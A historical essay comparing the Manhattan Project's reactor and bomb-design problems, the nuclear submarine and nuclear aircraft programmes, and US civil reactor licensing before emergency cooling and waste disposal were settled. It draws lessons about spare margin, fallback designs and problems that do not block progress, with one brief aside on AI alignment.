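The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as a by-product of fission. About six fissions in every hundred lead to iodine-135, which has a half-life of 6.6 hours and decays into xenon-135. The xenon has a half-life of 9.1 hours, and each nucleus of it is about 4,000 times as likely as a uranium-235 nucleus to absorb a slow neutron. The neutrons it absorbs can no longer split uranium.

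The trouble took hours to appear because a newly started reactor contains little iodine and almost no xenon. As the iodine builds up and decays into xenon, the xenon accumulates until it absorbs more neutrons than the reactor can spare. When the reaction stops, no new iodine forms. The xenon gradually decays into caesium-135, which absorbs few neutrons, and the reactor can start again.

It also explains why smaller reactors had given no clear warning. Once xenon has reached a steady level, the number of neutrons it absorbs per fission is

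γ × σφ / (λ + σφ).

Here γ is the number of xenon atoms produced per fission, about 0.065. λ is the rate at which xenon decays, and σφ is the rate at which a xenon atom absorbs neutrons, which rises with the reactor's power. At low power σφ is much smaller than λ, so most of the xenon decays before absorbing a neutron. At very high power nearly every xenon atom absorbs one, and the loss approaches 0.065 neutrons per fission. Each fission releases about 2.4 neutrons, so xenon can absorb up to 2.7% of them. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont had worried in early 1943 that the water-cooled design had only a 1% margin.

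B could make up the loss because DuPont had built it with 2,004 fuel channels, while the physicists' design needed only about 1,500. Loading more of them with uranium supplied enough extra neutrons to outweigh the xenon. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* credits the margin to an engineer named Worthington, who followed the normal practice of adding a third to a plant's capacity. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room* credits another DuPont engineer, George Graves, whose colleagues wrote a poem in which he demands spare capacity in case the physicists had missed something.

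The physicist John Wheeler had warned that fission products such as xenon might poison the reaction, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. But nobody had measured how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons, and the extra channels were a general precaution against mistakes in the physics. Some of the scientists had complained that DuPont was being too cautious.

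The margin was barely large enough. Physics Today reports that B settled at steady power with about 1,950 channels in use. Greenewalt thought the reactor would probably not have run at all without the extra channels. The formula suggests that it could have run with less fuel at a lower power, because xenon absorbs fewer neutrons there. It would have made plutonium more slowly, and DuPont would have had to redesign the other two reactors, one of which it had hardly begun.

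Even with the spare channels, reactor B did not reach full power until February 1945 (B. Cameron Reed, *Piles of piles*, 2020). The second and third reactors, D and F, started with full loads of fuel in December 1944 and February 1945.

### Why the plutonium gun could not work

By the time the B Reactor started up, Los Alamos had learned that its plutonium would not work in the intended bomb. The original plan for both uranium and plutonium was a gun that would fire one piece of the material into another, so that together they exceeded the critical mass. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a Los Alamos history, explains that this design seemed simpler and far more certain than the alternatives. The plutonium version, Thin Man, was 17 feet long.

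A stray neutron could start the chain reaction while the gun was still bringing the pieces together. The heat would then melt the pieces or drive them apart, and the bomb would fizzle. Some nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons, so the gun had to join the pieces before that happened. Its designers aimed for a speed of about 3,000 feet per second.

By December 1943 the physicist Emilio Segrè had found that, once cosmic rays were excluded, uranium released so few stray neutrons that the uranium gun could be slower, shorter and lighter than planned. Plutonium was harder to judge because the early samples came from cyclotrons, which exposed uranium to far fewer neutrons than a reactor would. In a reactor, some plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which often splits spontaneously. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had led the discovery of plutonium, had warned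 that this was likely.

X-10 supplied the first reactor-made plutonium in April 1944, according to *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (2021). Segrè's measurements soon cast doubt on the Thin Man gun design, and by July he had confirmed that this plutonium emitted too many neutrons for it. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) gives the emission rate of plutonium-240 as 920 neutrons per gram per second. For a rough calculation, suppose a gun must assemble 10 kilograms of plutonium, 1% of it plutonium-240. Those 100 grams release a neutron about every 11 microseconds. At 3,000 feet per second, the pieces take about 110 microseconds to cover the last 10 centimetres. On average, about ten neutrons appear in that time, so the chance of none is roughly 1 in 20,000. Not every neutron starts a chain reaction, but one would almost certainly start too early for the gun to work.

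The problem had no easy fix. Chemists could remove other impurities, but not plutonium-240, because it is chemically the same as plutonium-239. Separating the two by mass would have required another set of plants like those at Oak Ridge, and the separation would have been harder because they differ by only one atomic mass unit. Less time in the reactor would have produced purer plutonium, but less of it. Even with half as much plutonium-240, about five stray neutrons would have appeared while the gun brought the plutonium together.

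On 17 July 1944 the project stopped work on the plutonium gun. Two of the guns had arrived in March and passed their firing tests, but those tests could not reveal a fault in the plutonium. Hanford's first reactor was nearly complete, and the second was about half built. If nobody could design another kind of plutonium bomb, Hanford would contribute nothing to the war.

The project learned this in time because it had built X-10, a pilot plant at Oak Ridge. Its leaders had voted in December 1942 to skip a pilot plant for plutonium. When the main reactors moved to Hanford, Arthur Compton, who directed the reactor research, still saw no need for one at Oak Ridge, but DuPont insisted. Los Alamos did not receive any plutonium from Hanford until 2 February 1945, so without X-10 it would probably have discovered the problem about ten months later. X-10's power was too low to reveal the xenon problem,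 but it produced the kind of plutonium needed to test the gun.

### The switch to implosion

The alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides. Bringing the nuclei closer together lowers the critical mass, so a ball that is below the critical mass at normal density can be above it once compressed. The compression takes only a few microseconds. In the example above, if assembly took 3 microseconds, the chance that no stray neutron appeared during that time would be about three in four.

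The squeeze had to be almost perfectly even. An ordinary explosion spreads outwards from its starting point, so charges placed around a ball send curved waves into it that collide and leave it lopsided. The designers combined fast and slow explosives in blocks that reshaped each wave, much as a lens bends light, so that they all reached the centre together. Every block also had to detonate at almost exactly the same moment. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021) lists both tasks among the unknowns that Los Alamos faced, along with the shortage of plutonium for tests and its uncertain behaviour under compression.

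Los Alamos had a small head start on implosion. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing it since 1943, but his superior gave the work low priority and the early implosions were uneven. Late that year the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a much faster implosion would be more even and would need less plutonium, and Oppenheimer assigned more people to the work. After the plutonium gun failed, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, with one division for the explosives and another for experiments and the design of the bomb.

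In August 1944 Groves promised the Army a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. He hoped to have small implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well. The uranium gun was therefore a limited fallback, because it would supply few bombs and military planners thought that winning the war would take more than one.

The implosion design was approved only in March 1945. The engineers were confident enough in the uranium gun to use it without a full test, but not in implosion. They had ordered a steel container weighing more than 200 tons to catch the scarce plutonium if the conventional explosives went off without a nuclear explosion, but did not use it in the final test. That test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July. Theorists had recently hoped for a yield of about 5,000 tons of TNT, and Gosling puts the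 actual yield at 18,600. A uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and an implosion bomb struck Nagasaki three days later.

### Money, alternatives, margin and luck

The project needed money for everything else, including the replacement barrier and the extra channels at Hanford. But with more money, the project still would not have predicted the xenon poisoning, and Groves still would not have known which barrier to choose. Money was most useful when spent on limiting the damage from mistakes.

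Having alternative methods probably mattered most. Without Y-12 there would have been no uranium bomb in August 1945, and without the early work on implosion the plutonium might have arrived at Los Alamos with no bomb design that could use it. But the alternatives shared some risks. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimates had suggested. If the true figure had been several times higher still, every production method would have fallen short.

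Spare margin decided the outcome only at Hanford, but unlike the alternatives, it let DuPont's engineers guard against an error without knowing what it was. They only had to know that the physicists had probably missed something. They were lucky that the error was small enough for the margin to cover. The project was also lucky that Abelson had kept developing his rejected method with Navy money, and that the uranium gun worked the first time anyone used it.

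These problems were impossible to overlook, and people could learn from them without first surviving a catastrophe. A plant without a barrier could not enrich uranium, the reactor's instruments showed the power falling, and Segrè found the fault in the gun design before anyone had built a bomb that used it. Alignment failures might go unnoticed until they cause a catastrophe, which is one reason to doubt that a "Manhattan Project" for AI alignment would go the same way.

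The plant that extracted plutonium at Hanford also produced highly radioactive liquid waste, which workers put into underground tanks. Production could continue without a permanent solution for the waste, so the wartime managers left that problem to their successors. The bomb was ready within three years, but the clean-up at Hanford is still unfinished more than eighty years later.

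## Nuclear submarines and nuclear aircraft: similar bets, opposite results

The wartime reactors at Hanford stood on land, so their weight hardly mattered. In 1946 the US Navy and the Army Air Forces both began to study whether a reactor could power a vehicle. A nuclear submarine could stay submerged for weeks because a reactor needs no air, and a nuclear bomber could reach any target and return without refuelling. Both services depended on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories, and both sent people to Oak Ridge.

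The submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. The aircraft never flew on nuclear power, and President John F. Kennedy ended the programme in 1961. In the meantime the Navy had made another bet, designing its Polaris missile around a warhead that did not yet exist.

### Why the submarine needed zirconium

Captain Hyman Rickover led the small Navy group that went to Oak Ridge in June 1946. The most promising design for a submarine was a pressurised-water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the uranium fuel. The fuel needs a metal casing to keep the water off it. The metal has to resist corrosion by very hot water, stay strong under intense radiation, and absorb few of the neutrons that the chain reaction needs.

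*History of the Development of Zirconium Alloys for Use in Nuclear Reactors* (Rickover, Geiger and Lustman, 1975) reports that stainless steel, aluminium and beryllium all had drawbacks. Zirconium resisted corrosion fairly well but seemed to absorb too many neutrons. In December 1947 Rickover learned that researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge had found out why. Natural zirconium contains about 2% hafnium by weight, or roughly one atom in a hundred. A hafnium atom is more than 500 times as likely as a zirconium atom to absorb a slow neutron, so the hafnium caused about 85% of the absorption. The two metals are hard to separate because they are chemically very similar, but the researchers had done it in the laboratory.

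Rickover chose zirconium at once. American manufacturers had produced only a few hundred pounds of it in 1945. Nobody knew how much a submarine would need, whether a factory could make it pure enough, or whether removing the hafnium would ruin the metal's resistance to corrosion.

Rickover had two fallbacks if zirconium failed. The first was stainless steel, which many of the project's engineers recommended as the safer choice, according to *Protection for Fuel Elements*, an Atomic Insights blog post on the history of reactor fuel. Steel would have required far more uranium. The second was a different reactor. Rickover's organisation was also developing one cooled by liquid sodium and, until 1949, a gas-cooled one, as the Naval Submarine League recounts. Only the pressurised-water project had committed to zirconium, so trouble with the metal would not have stopped the sodium design. The Navy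 put a sodium-cooled reactor into its second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, but later replaced it with a pressurised-water one.

### From laboratory metal to a working submarine

In early 1950, Bettis, the laboratory near Pittsburgh that was developing the submarine's reactor, calculated that it needed 30,000 pounds of purified zirconium for Mark I, a full prototype on land in Idaho. AEC officials thought large-scale production was premature because Rickover could not give them exact quantities or specifications, and because research already under way might lead to a cheaper process. The price did fall, from about $235 a pound in 1948 to less than $10 in 1956, but Rickover's schedule called for a submarine by January 1955.

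The AEC ordered zirconium from a commercial supplier in April 1950. Bettis had received none by the end of July, and the AEC allowed it to build its own plant. Oak Ridge removed the hafnium at Y-12, the wartime uranium plant, and a government plant in Oregon turned the purified compound into a spongy metal. Bettis then converted the sponge into a vapour that broke down on a hot filament, leaving a bar of very pure zirconium. Bettis made about 80,000 pounds this way by June 1952. The Mark I prototype used about half of it and reached full power in June 1953.

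These bars were expensive and varied in quality, so Rickover wanted an alloy for *Nautilus* that could be made directly from the sponge. The first, Zircaloy-1, contained 2.5% tin. Corrosion usually slows as a metal ages, but tests in 1952 showed that Zircaloy-1 corroded faster over time, and Rickover stopped production. Bettis had also been testing other alloys, including an ingot accidentally contaminated with stainless steel, and found that iron, nickel and chromium improved corrosion resistance. On 28 August 1952, with *Nautilus* already under construction, Rickover approved Zircaloy-2, a new alloy containing all three, although nobody had yet melted an ingot of it. The alloy worked, and *Nautilus* got under way on 17 January 1955.

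Rickover later insisted that these decisions were "not gambles but risks", though he was accepting a medal for his work on zirconium at the time and had some reason to play down his luck. Still, testing revealed the fault in Zircaloy-1 before the alloy reached the submarine, and had already pointed to a replacement. The first bet on zirconium was also cheap. Even at the highest price in the 1950 contract, $110 a pound, the whole order would have cost $3.3 million plus the raw material.

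By 1962 the Navy was operating 27 nuclear submarines and three nuclear surface ships, according to the Department of Energy's summary of *Nuclear Navy* (1974), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan. Most American civil power reactors descend from the submarine design.

### Polaris: a missile designed around a forecast

An early proposal for a nuclear submarine called it "an ideal carrier and launcher of rocketed atomic bombs" (quoted in U.S. Naval Institute, 1970). Ten years later, in early 1956, the rockets were still too big. The Navy's best candidate was Jupiter S, a solid-fuelled missile that was 44 feet long and weighed 160,000 pounds. A large submarine could carry only four, according to Watson's history from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

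That summer the Navy sponsored Project Nobska, a study of undersea warfare at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. On 18 July Edward Teller, a physicist from the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, told the meeting that a much lighter one-megaton warhead would be feasible within five years. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* describes this as a radical idea at the time. When someone asked whether it applied to the Navy's missile, Teller asked why anyone would put a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon. According to the Naval Submarine League, he was predicting that the weight of a megaton warhead would fall by almost a factor of three.

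Jupiter S was meant to carry a 3,000-pound warhead, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing, so it needed about 53 pounds of missile for every pound of warhead. At that ratio, a 1,000-pound warhead would still need a missile of about 53,000 pounds. The Navy planned a missile of about 30,000 pounds, so it was counting on lighter guidance and better rockets as well as a lighter warhead.

Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, asked the AEC to confirm Teller's forecast before he relied on it. The AEC gave its unconditional support on 27 September 1956, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The check was useful but not independent, because Livermore was an AEC laboratory and stood to gain the work.

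On 20 July 1960 the submarine *George Washington* fired two Polaris missiles while submerged. Brookings' *Polaris A-1 Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile* calls this the first successful full-scale test. The submarine left on the first Polaris patrol that November. The first warheads yielded about 600 kilotons, well short of a megaton, and a version above one megaton followed in 1962. Teller was therefore roughly right, which was enough for the Navy. A missile with a smaller explosion or a shorter range was still useful, and the Navy could improve it later.

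### Why an aircraft struggles to carry a reactor

NACA's *Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion* (1957), a talk from the government's aeronautical research agency, explains the difficulty using a large conventional aircraft. Structure and payload make up half its weight, and engines and fuel make up the rest. The uranium in a reactor weighs very little. If the reactor and its shield weigh no more than the fuel they replace, the aircraft can fly as fast as before with almost unlimited range. If they weigh more, it must fly slower, and if they weigh too much, it cannot take off.

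The shield is heavy because it has to stop two kinds of radiation. Gamma rays require a dense material such as lead, and neutrons require one rich in hydrogen, such as water or paraffin. About five centimetres of lead cuts a reactor's gamma rays by a factor of ten, and a layer that thick around a sphere one metre in radius weighs about 16,500 pounds. Cutting the gamma rays a thousandfold takes more than 50,000 pounds of lead, not counting the neutron shielding. A smaller reactor helps little, because halving the power saves only about a third of one five-centimetre layer.

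A thick wall between the reactor and the crew was not enough, because air, the ground and the aircraft's own structure scatter radiation, and some reaches the crew from other directions. Designers could save weight by putting part of the shield around the reactor and part around the smaller crew compartment. But this exposed the rest of the aircraft to more radiation, which can weaken materials and make them radioactive, so the aircraft is harder for ground crews to handle.

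The last design, the NX-2, shows how much weight was at stake. Pratt & Whitney Aircraft's *ANP Powerplant Data* (1965) gives these planned figures:

| Part of the NX-2 | Weight in pounds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Shield around the reactors | 40,200 | 9% |
| Shield around the crew | 34,100 | 7% |
| Both shields | 74,300 | 16% |
| Whole aircraft | 467,000 | 100% |

If half the aircraft's weight was available for propulsion, the shields took nearly a third of that half. The two reactors, the engines and the equipment that moved heat between them had to share the remaining weight. *Nautilus* displaced about 3,500 tons, so shields of the same weight would have made up only about 1% of the submarine's weight.

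Heat was the other major difficulty. In an ordinary jet engine, the fuel burns in the air, so the air can be hotter than the metal around it. A reactor heats the air through its walls, so the air has to be cooler than the walls. Cooler air gives less thrust, so the aircraft needs bigger engines, which leaves less weight for the shield.

General Electric worked on a design that passed air straight through the reactor. Pratt & Whitney's design used liquid metal to carry the heat to the engines, which allowed a smaller reactor and a lighter shield. But liquid metal is corrosive, and the extra equipment added weight.

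### What the aircraft programme tested

General Electric ran a jet engine entirely on reactor heat in January 1956, according to GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963). By January 1961 it had also started two engines on nuclear heat alone. These ground tests in Idaho proved that a reactor could power a jet engine, but not that an aircraft could lift the reactor, shield and engines together.

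The Air Force also flew a converted B-36 bomber, the NB-36H, with a working reactor on board. It made 47 flights between 1955 and 1957, with the crew in a 12-ton shielded compartment. The reactor did not drive the aircraft and produced only three megawatts, as Brookings notes. The NX-2's two reactors were to produce 400. Engineers used the flights to study radiation and shielding in the air, but could not learn from them whether a shield for a reactor more than a hundred times as powerful would be light enough to fly.

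Planners also left the danger of a crash until late. In 1952 the AEC agreed to let the Air Force use part of its Idaho reactor site for test flights. A committee on the hazards first met in late 1957, eleven years after the programme began. It advised against any peacetime test flight over the continental United States if a crash could release a significant amount of radioactive material. A year later the AEC decided not to allow test flights from Idaho or any of its other sites. By then the Air Force had spent about $780,000 on designs for the Idaho flight base. The crash danger was a non-blocking problem, since an aircraft that was unsafe in a crash could still have flown.

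### Why Kennedy cancelled it

The nuclear aircraft programme cost $1.04 billion. GAO blamed some of the waste on changing goals and listed eight changes of emphasis between 1952 and 1961. About $17 million went on facilities that the programme hardly used, including a hangar for aircraft that were never built.

Steadier management would probably have saved money, but the weight and heat problems would have remained. In 1955 the Air Force asked for a bomber that could cruise on nuclear power and burn ordinary fuel for a supersonic dash near the target. Detailed design work showed that the aircraft would be heavier, and its dash shorter, than planned, because the available materials could not meet the reactor's requirements. The government cancelled that version in December 1956.

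Experts still disagreed about whether to fly a simpler aircraft. In 1959 an AEC advisory committee judged that General Electric's reactor could power an experimental aircraft. The Pentagon's research director replied that the programme was at least four years from an aircraft "which can just barely fly". He complained that the programme had spent very little of its money on a high-performance reactor because it kept looking for short cuts to an early flight. Meanwhile, conventional bombers had improved and ballistic missiles had arrived. A Defense Department study concluded that nuclear aircraft offered no substantial advantage over conventional ones.

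Kennedy told Congress in March 1961 that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. He estimated that the first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion.

### Could an observer in 1950 have told them apart?

Official opinion would not have helped much in predicting which project would succeed. The Lexington report, a 1948 review that MIT organised for the AEC, found a "strong probability" that some kind of nuclear-powered flight was achievable with enough money and skilled people. It estimated that the work would take about 15 years and cost well over $1 billion. The aircraft programme had roughly that much time and money, and failed. The submarine project, meanwhile, was still waiting for its first delivery of zirconium in the summer of 1950.

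Counting reactor designs could also have misled an observer, because both programmes soon had two main ones. The submarine's sodium-cooled design was a better hedge because it did not depend on zirconium, whereas both aircraft designs needed a light shield and materials that could survive extreme heat.

The observer could have learned more by asking how good each machine had to be and what remained unknown. A heavy, slow nuclear submarine could still stay underwater far longer than a diesel one, but a heavy, slow nuclear bomber had to compete with conventional bombers that were getting better every year. Researchers had already measured how few neutrons pure zirconium absorbed, so the submarine project mainly had to make enough of it and keep it from corroding, while the aircraft needed materials that nobody had yet found.

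The submarine does better on these questions, though they are easier to choose now that we know the results. They would not have revealed the fault in Zircaloy-1, or how quickly missiles would improve. We also cannot apply them to Polaris in 1950, because Teller did not make his forecast until 1956. A careful observer in 1950 might reasonably have supported a small research programme on reactor materials and shielding for aircraft. The case for building hangars and designing bombers was much weaker. The Air Force's own design work had shown why by the end of 1956, but the programme continued for another four years.

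## Civil nuclear power: reactors licensed before emergency cooling and waste disposal were settled

Between 1965 and 1968 American utilities ordered 72 nuclear power reactors, many of them larger reactors of the same type as the one in the submarine *Nautilus*. Nobody had yet tested whether emergency cooling would save a large reactor in an accident, and there was no permanent place to put the used fuel. A plant could make electricity without solving either problem, so both were non-blocking. By about 1980 engineers had a fairly good answer to the accident they feared most, but the United States still has nowhere to dispose of the fuel.

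### Why a reactor stays hot after it shuts down

Operators can stop a chain reaction in a couple of seconds by dropping in control rods that absorb neutrons. But the fragments of split nuclei are radioactive, and they keep giving off heat as they decay. Nobody can switch off this decay heat. A common approximation for its share of the reactor's full power is

0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2),

where t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor ran beforehand, both in seconds. A plant that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat. If it has run for a year, the formula gives these figures:

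| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 190 |
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 |
| 1 year | 0.03% | 0.8 |

An hour after a reactor shuts down, its fuel can still boil away about 50 tonnes of water per hour. This is harmless as long as pumps keep supplying water.

Engineers worried most about a sudden break in one of the large pipes that carry water to the reactor. A pressurised-water reactor runs at around 300°C, and only high pressure keeps the water liquid. When a pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, and the water flashes into steam and rushes out. The chain reaction stops, partly because these reactors need water to slow their neutrons, but the fuel keeps producing decay heat.

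Within seconds the cladding, the zirconium alloy casing around the fuel, starts to overheat. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, releasing more heat and producing hydrogen, which can explode. The reaction also makes the cladding brittle. If the cladding shatters, the fuel can collapse into a heap that water cannot flow through, and the fuel may then melt. The emergency core cooling system, a set of tanks and pumps, should refill the reactor before this happens.

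### Why containment was no longer enough

As Walker explains in *Containing the Atom* (1992), reactor experts had long accepted that a core might melt. They relied on the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to keep the radioactive material in. The building was a good fallback for small plants because it did not depend on emergency cooling.

By the late 1960s, manufacturers were selling 1,000-megawatt designs, although operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over reactor regulation from the AEC. A reactor with five times the power produces five times the decay heat, but a lump of melted fuel with five times the volume has only about 2.9 times the surface area, so each square metre has to shed 1.7 times as much heat. Manufacturers had also not enlarged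 the containment buildings in proportion, which left less room for steam and gas. Experts began to fear that melted fuel would burn through the reactor vessel and then the concrete floor, or cause an explosion that broke the building open.

The AEC's independent safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, raised the problem in 1966 when they reviewed two proposed plants, Dresden III in Illinois and Indian Point II in New York. General Electric had no way to deal with a melted core. Westinghouse offered a water-cooled "core catcher" beneath the reactor, but did not regard it as proven. Both companies relied on emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown.

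The committee approved the two plants with better emergency cooling. It also drafted a letter calling for vigorous research on reactors that could survive a meltdown if the cooling failed, with results due within two years. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, worried about the effect on the industry and persuaded the committee to hold the letter back until a task force had studied the question.

The task force reported in October 1967. It judged the existing cooling systems reliable enough, but could not say with certainty that containment would survive a meltdown. Its chairman, William Ergen, and a minority of its members thought many of the conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact" (Walker). The AEC published the report with a press release that did not mention the findings.

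Public safety now depended on emergency cooling equipment that nobody had tried in a working reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was legally responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, kept issuing construction permits. Its regulatory staff expected the test results before most of the new plants were ready to run.

### A late test and a bad surprise

The most important planned test was LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Test), a small reactor in Idaho built so that researchers could deliberately drain its cooling water. In 1967 the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, planned to start the tests with nuclear fuel in May 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC expected them in late 1974. Walker blames the delay on poor management by Phillips, a redesign, strict quality rules and a shortage of money. The AEC gave higher priority to its next type of reactor, the breeder, which makes more fuel than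 it uses. It cut spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors from over $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

Government budget officials had asked why the AEC needed more safety research on reactors it was already licensing as safe. The AEC replied that it had issued mostly construction permits and that many questions remained before the plants could operate. This was a fair answer, but it meant the research was urgent, and the AEC did not treat it that way.

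While LOFT was under construction, researchers in Idaho ran smaller "semiscale" experiments with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a real reactor. In four tests in November and December 1970, they let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break.

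These results are less alarming than they sound, because the model had only one loop of pipes. A power reactor has two to four, so water in a real plant would have had other ways to reach the core. But the researchers' calculations had not predicted the results, and manufacturers were using the same kinds of calculation to show that their cooling systems would work.

Tests at Oak Ridge raised a second concern. Manufacturers claimed that cladding would hold up below 2,700°F (1,480°C). The researchers found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. They also found that it could swell much more than industry tests had suggested, and that the swelling might block the flow of water.

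The AEC tried to keep the results of the semiscale tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971, when 11 plants were operating and the AEC was reviewing more than 50 applications. On 19 June the AEC issued interim rules, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Under these rules, cladding could not exceed 2,300°F in a pipe-break accident, and designers had to assume that all the emergency coolant injected while the reactor was emptying would be lost.

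These rules relied on an option the AEC had always had, which was to make plants run at lower power. This gave some added safety because a reactor running at lower power produces less decay heat. Estimates of the reduction in output ranged from 2% at Indian Point II to 7 or 8% at two reactors in Florida. The industry was strongly opposed, although a few per cent of output was a small loss if the cooling really was in doubt.

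### The hearings and the 2,200°F limit

The interim rules did not settle the dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had begun to challenge reactor licences, called them vague, and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories privately shared the group's doubts. In December 1971 the board considering a licence for Indian Point II said it did not have enough information to grant one. The cooling problem was now delaying a plant, which made the problem harder for the AEC to put off.

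The AEC held public hearings from January 1972 to July 1973 and announced the final rules that December. The rules lowered the limit on cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and limited oxidation of the cladding wall to 17% of its thickness. In their closing statement, now in the NRC's records, the regulatory staff based the lower temperature limit on experiments with brittle zirconium.

*Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* (Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues, 2026) explains that both numbers were stand-ins for the real aim of keeping the fuel in a shape that water could cool. Neither number marks the point where fuel melts. The AEC also wrote a separate requirement into the rules that the fuel keep a coolable shape, in case it failed in a way nobody had foreseen.

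Later evidence gave the limits mixed support. Chung and Garde (1979) suddenly cooled hot, oxidised tubes, struck those that did not break with a pendulum, and concluded that the limits were conservative. But Hache and Chung (2001), in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, warned that newer alloys, and fuel that had spent longer in a reactor, were still poorly understood. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, a proposal to revise the rules, cites research that found new ways that cladding can become brittle. These later concerns support the AEC's decision to add the general requirement.

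### What LOFT found in 1978

LOFT ran its first nuclear test on 9 December 1978, more than seven years behind the schedule set in 1967. By then about 70 power reactors were operating in the United States.

The test simulated the complete break of a main inlet pipe. The control rods were fully in after 1.7 seconds, and the cladding reached its highest temperature about four seconds later. Emergency water began to enter from a pressurised tank at 18 seconds, and the core was full again at 55 seconds.

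The cladding stayed much cooler than expected. *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site, gives the predicted peak as 1,350°F (732°C). *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) reports a measured peak of 960°F (516°C). *Preliminary posttest analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiment L2-2* reports that peak temperatures across 24 sensors averaged 166°C below the prediction.

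The computer model was wrong in the safe direction. It failed to predict that about seven seconds after the break, water would sweep back through the core and wet the fuel. Leach and Linebarger traced the wetting to an abrupt drop in the flow out of the broken pipe. They adjusted the model until it reproduced the first test, then used it to predict a second test at higher power in May 1979, but it missed the wetting again. The peak temperature in that test was 1,186°F, still far below the limit.

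Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Time that the test was meaningless because the LOFT reactor had less than 2% of the output of a typical plant. This goes too far, since the test could have revealed a serious flaw and did not. But Kendall was right that engineers still needed a model to apply the result to a large reactor, and the model had just failed to predict something important.

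LOFT therefore gave good evidence that emergency cooling could handle a large pipe break. If the tests had shown the opposite, the country would have had to modify about 70 plants, run them at lower power or close them. Walker concludes that the cooling problem "eventually proved to be" resolvable with time, money and effort. The AEC was probably right that emergency cooling was likely to work. Its mistake was to let the main test slip by seven years while the number of plants that depended on the result kept growing.

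### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, less than four months after the first LOFT test, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. No large pipe had broken, and the emergency cooling started as designed.

The accident began when pumps outside the reactor's own water circuit stopped. The reactor shut down, but decay heat raised the pressure and forced open a relief valve. The valve stuck open after the pressure fell, and water kept escaping through it. The emergency pumps came on to replace the lost water, but the operators shut them down because they thought the reactor had too much. Later they stopped the main circulating pumps. The water level dropped below the top of the core, and about half of the core melted, according to the NRC.

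The operators had been watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that connects to the top of the cooling system and controls its pressure. Normally, a full pressuriser means the reactor below is full too. But if water leaks out at the top of the tank while water elsewhere starts to boil, steam takes up space lower down and pushes water up into the tank. The gauge then shows plenty of water even though the core is running dry.

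LOFT's engineers quickly changed their plans so that they could study small leaks. On 31 May 1979, in a test without nuclear heat, they opened a break at the top of the pressuriser. Leach and Linebarger found that the pressuriser filled after water began boiling elsewhere in the system, and that its gauge read too high. They also found their models less accurate for small leaks than for large ones.

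The safety debate had concentrated on the largest break because engineers assumed that a system able to cope with it could cope with anything smaller. This was reasonable for the pumps, but it ignored the possibility that operators would switch them off. In 1975 a government study had already found that small leaks and human error could contribute a great deal to the danger of a reactor accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve in about twenty minutes. The operators at Three Mile Island never heard about the incident.

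The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and there was no major release of radioactive material. The AEC's advisers had been right that nobody could count on the containment holding, but it was still worth having. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the reactors shut down properly after an earthquake, but a tsunami cut off the power for cooling. Decay heat melted three cores, and the containment leaked. By then engineers had solved the pipe-break problem fairly well, but not the wider problem of keeping a reactor cool whatever happens.

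### Waste disposal looked easy

Used fuel has to stay isolated from people for many thousands of years. In 1957 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences told the Atomic Energy Commission that the United States had many places where it could safely bury radioactive waste, although much research remained. The committee thought salt beds were the most promising. Salt dissolves easily in water, so an ancient salt bed must have stayed dry. Salt also flows slowly, which closes cracks.

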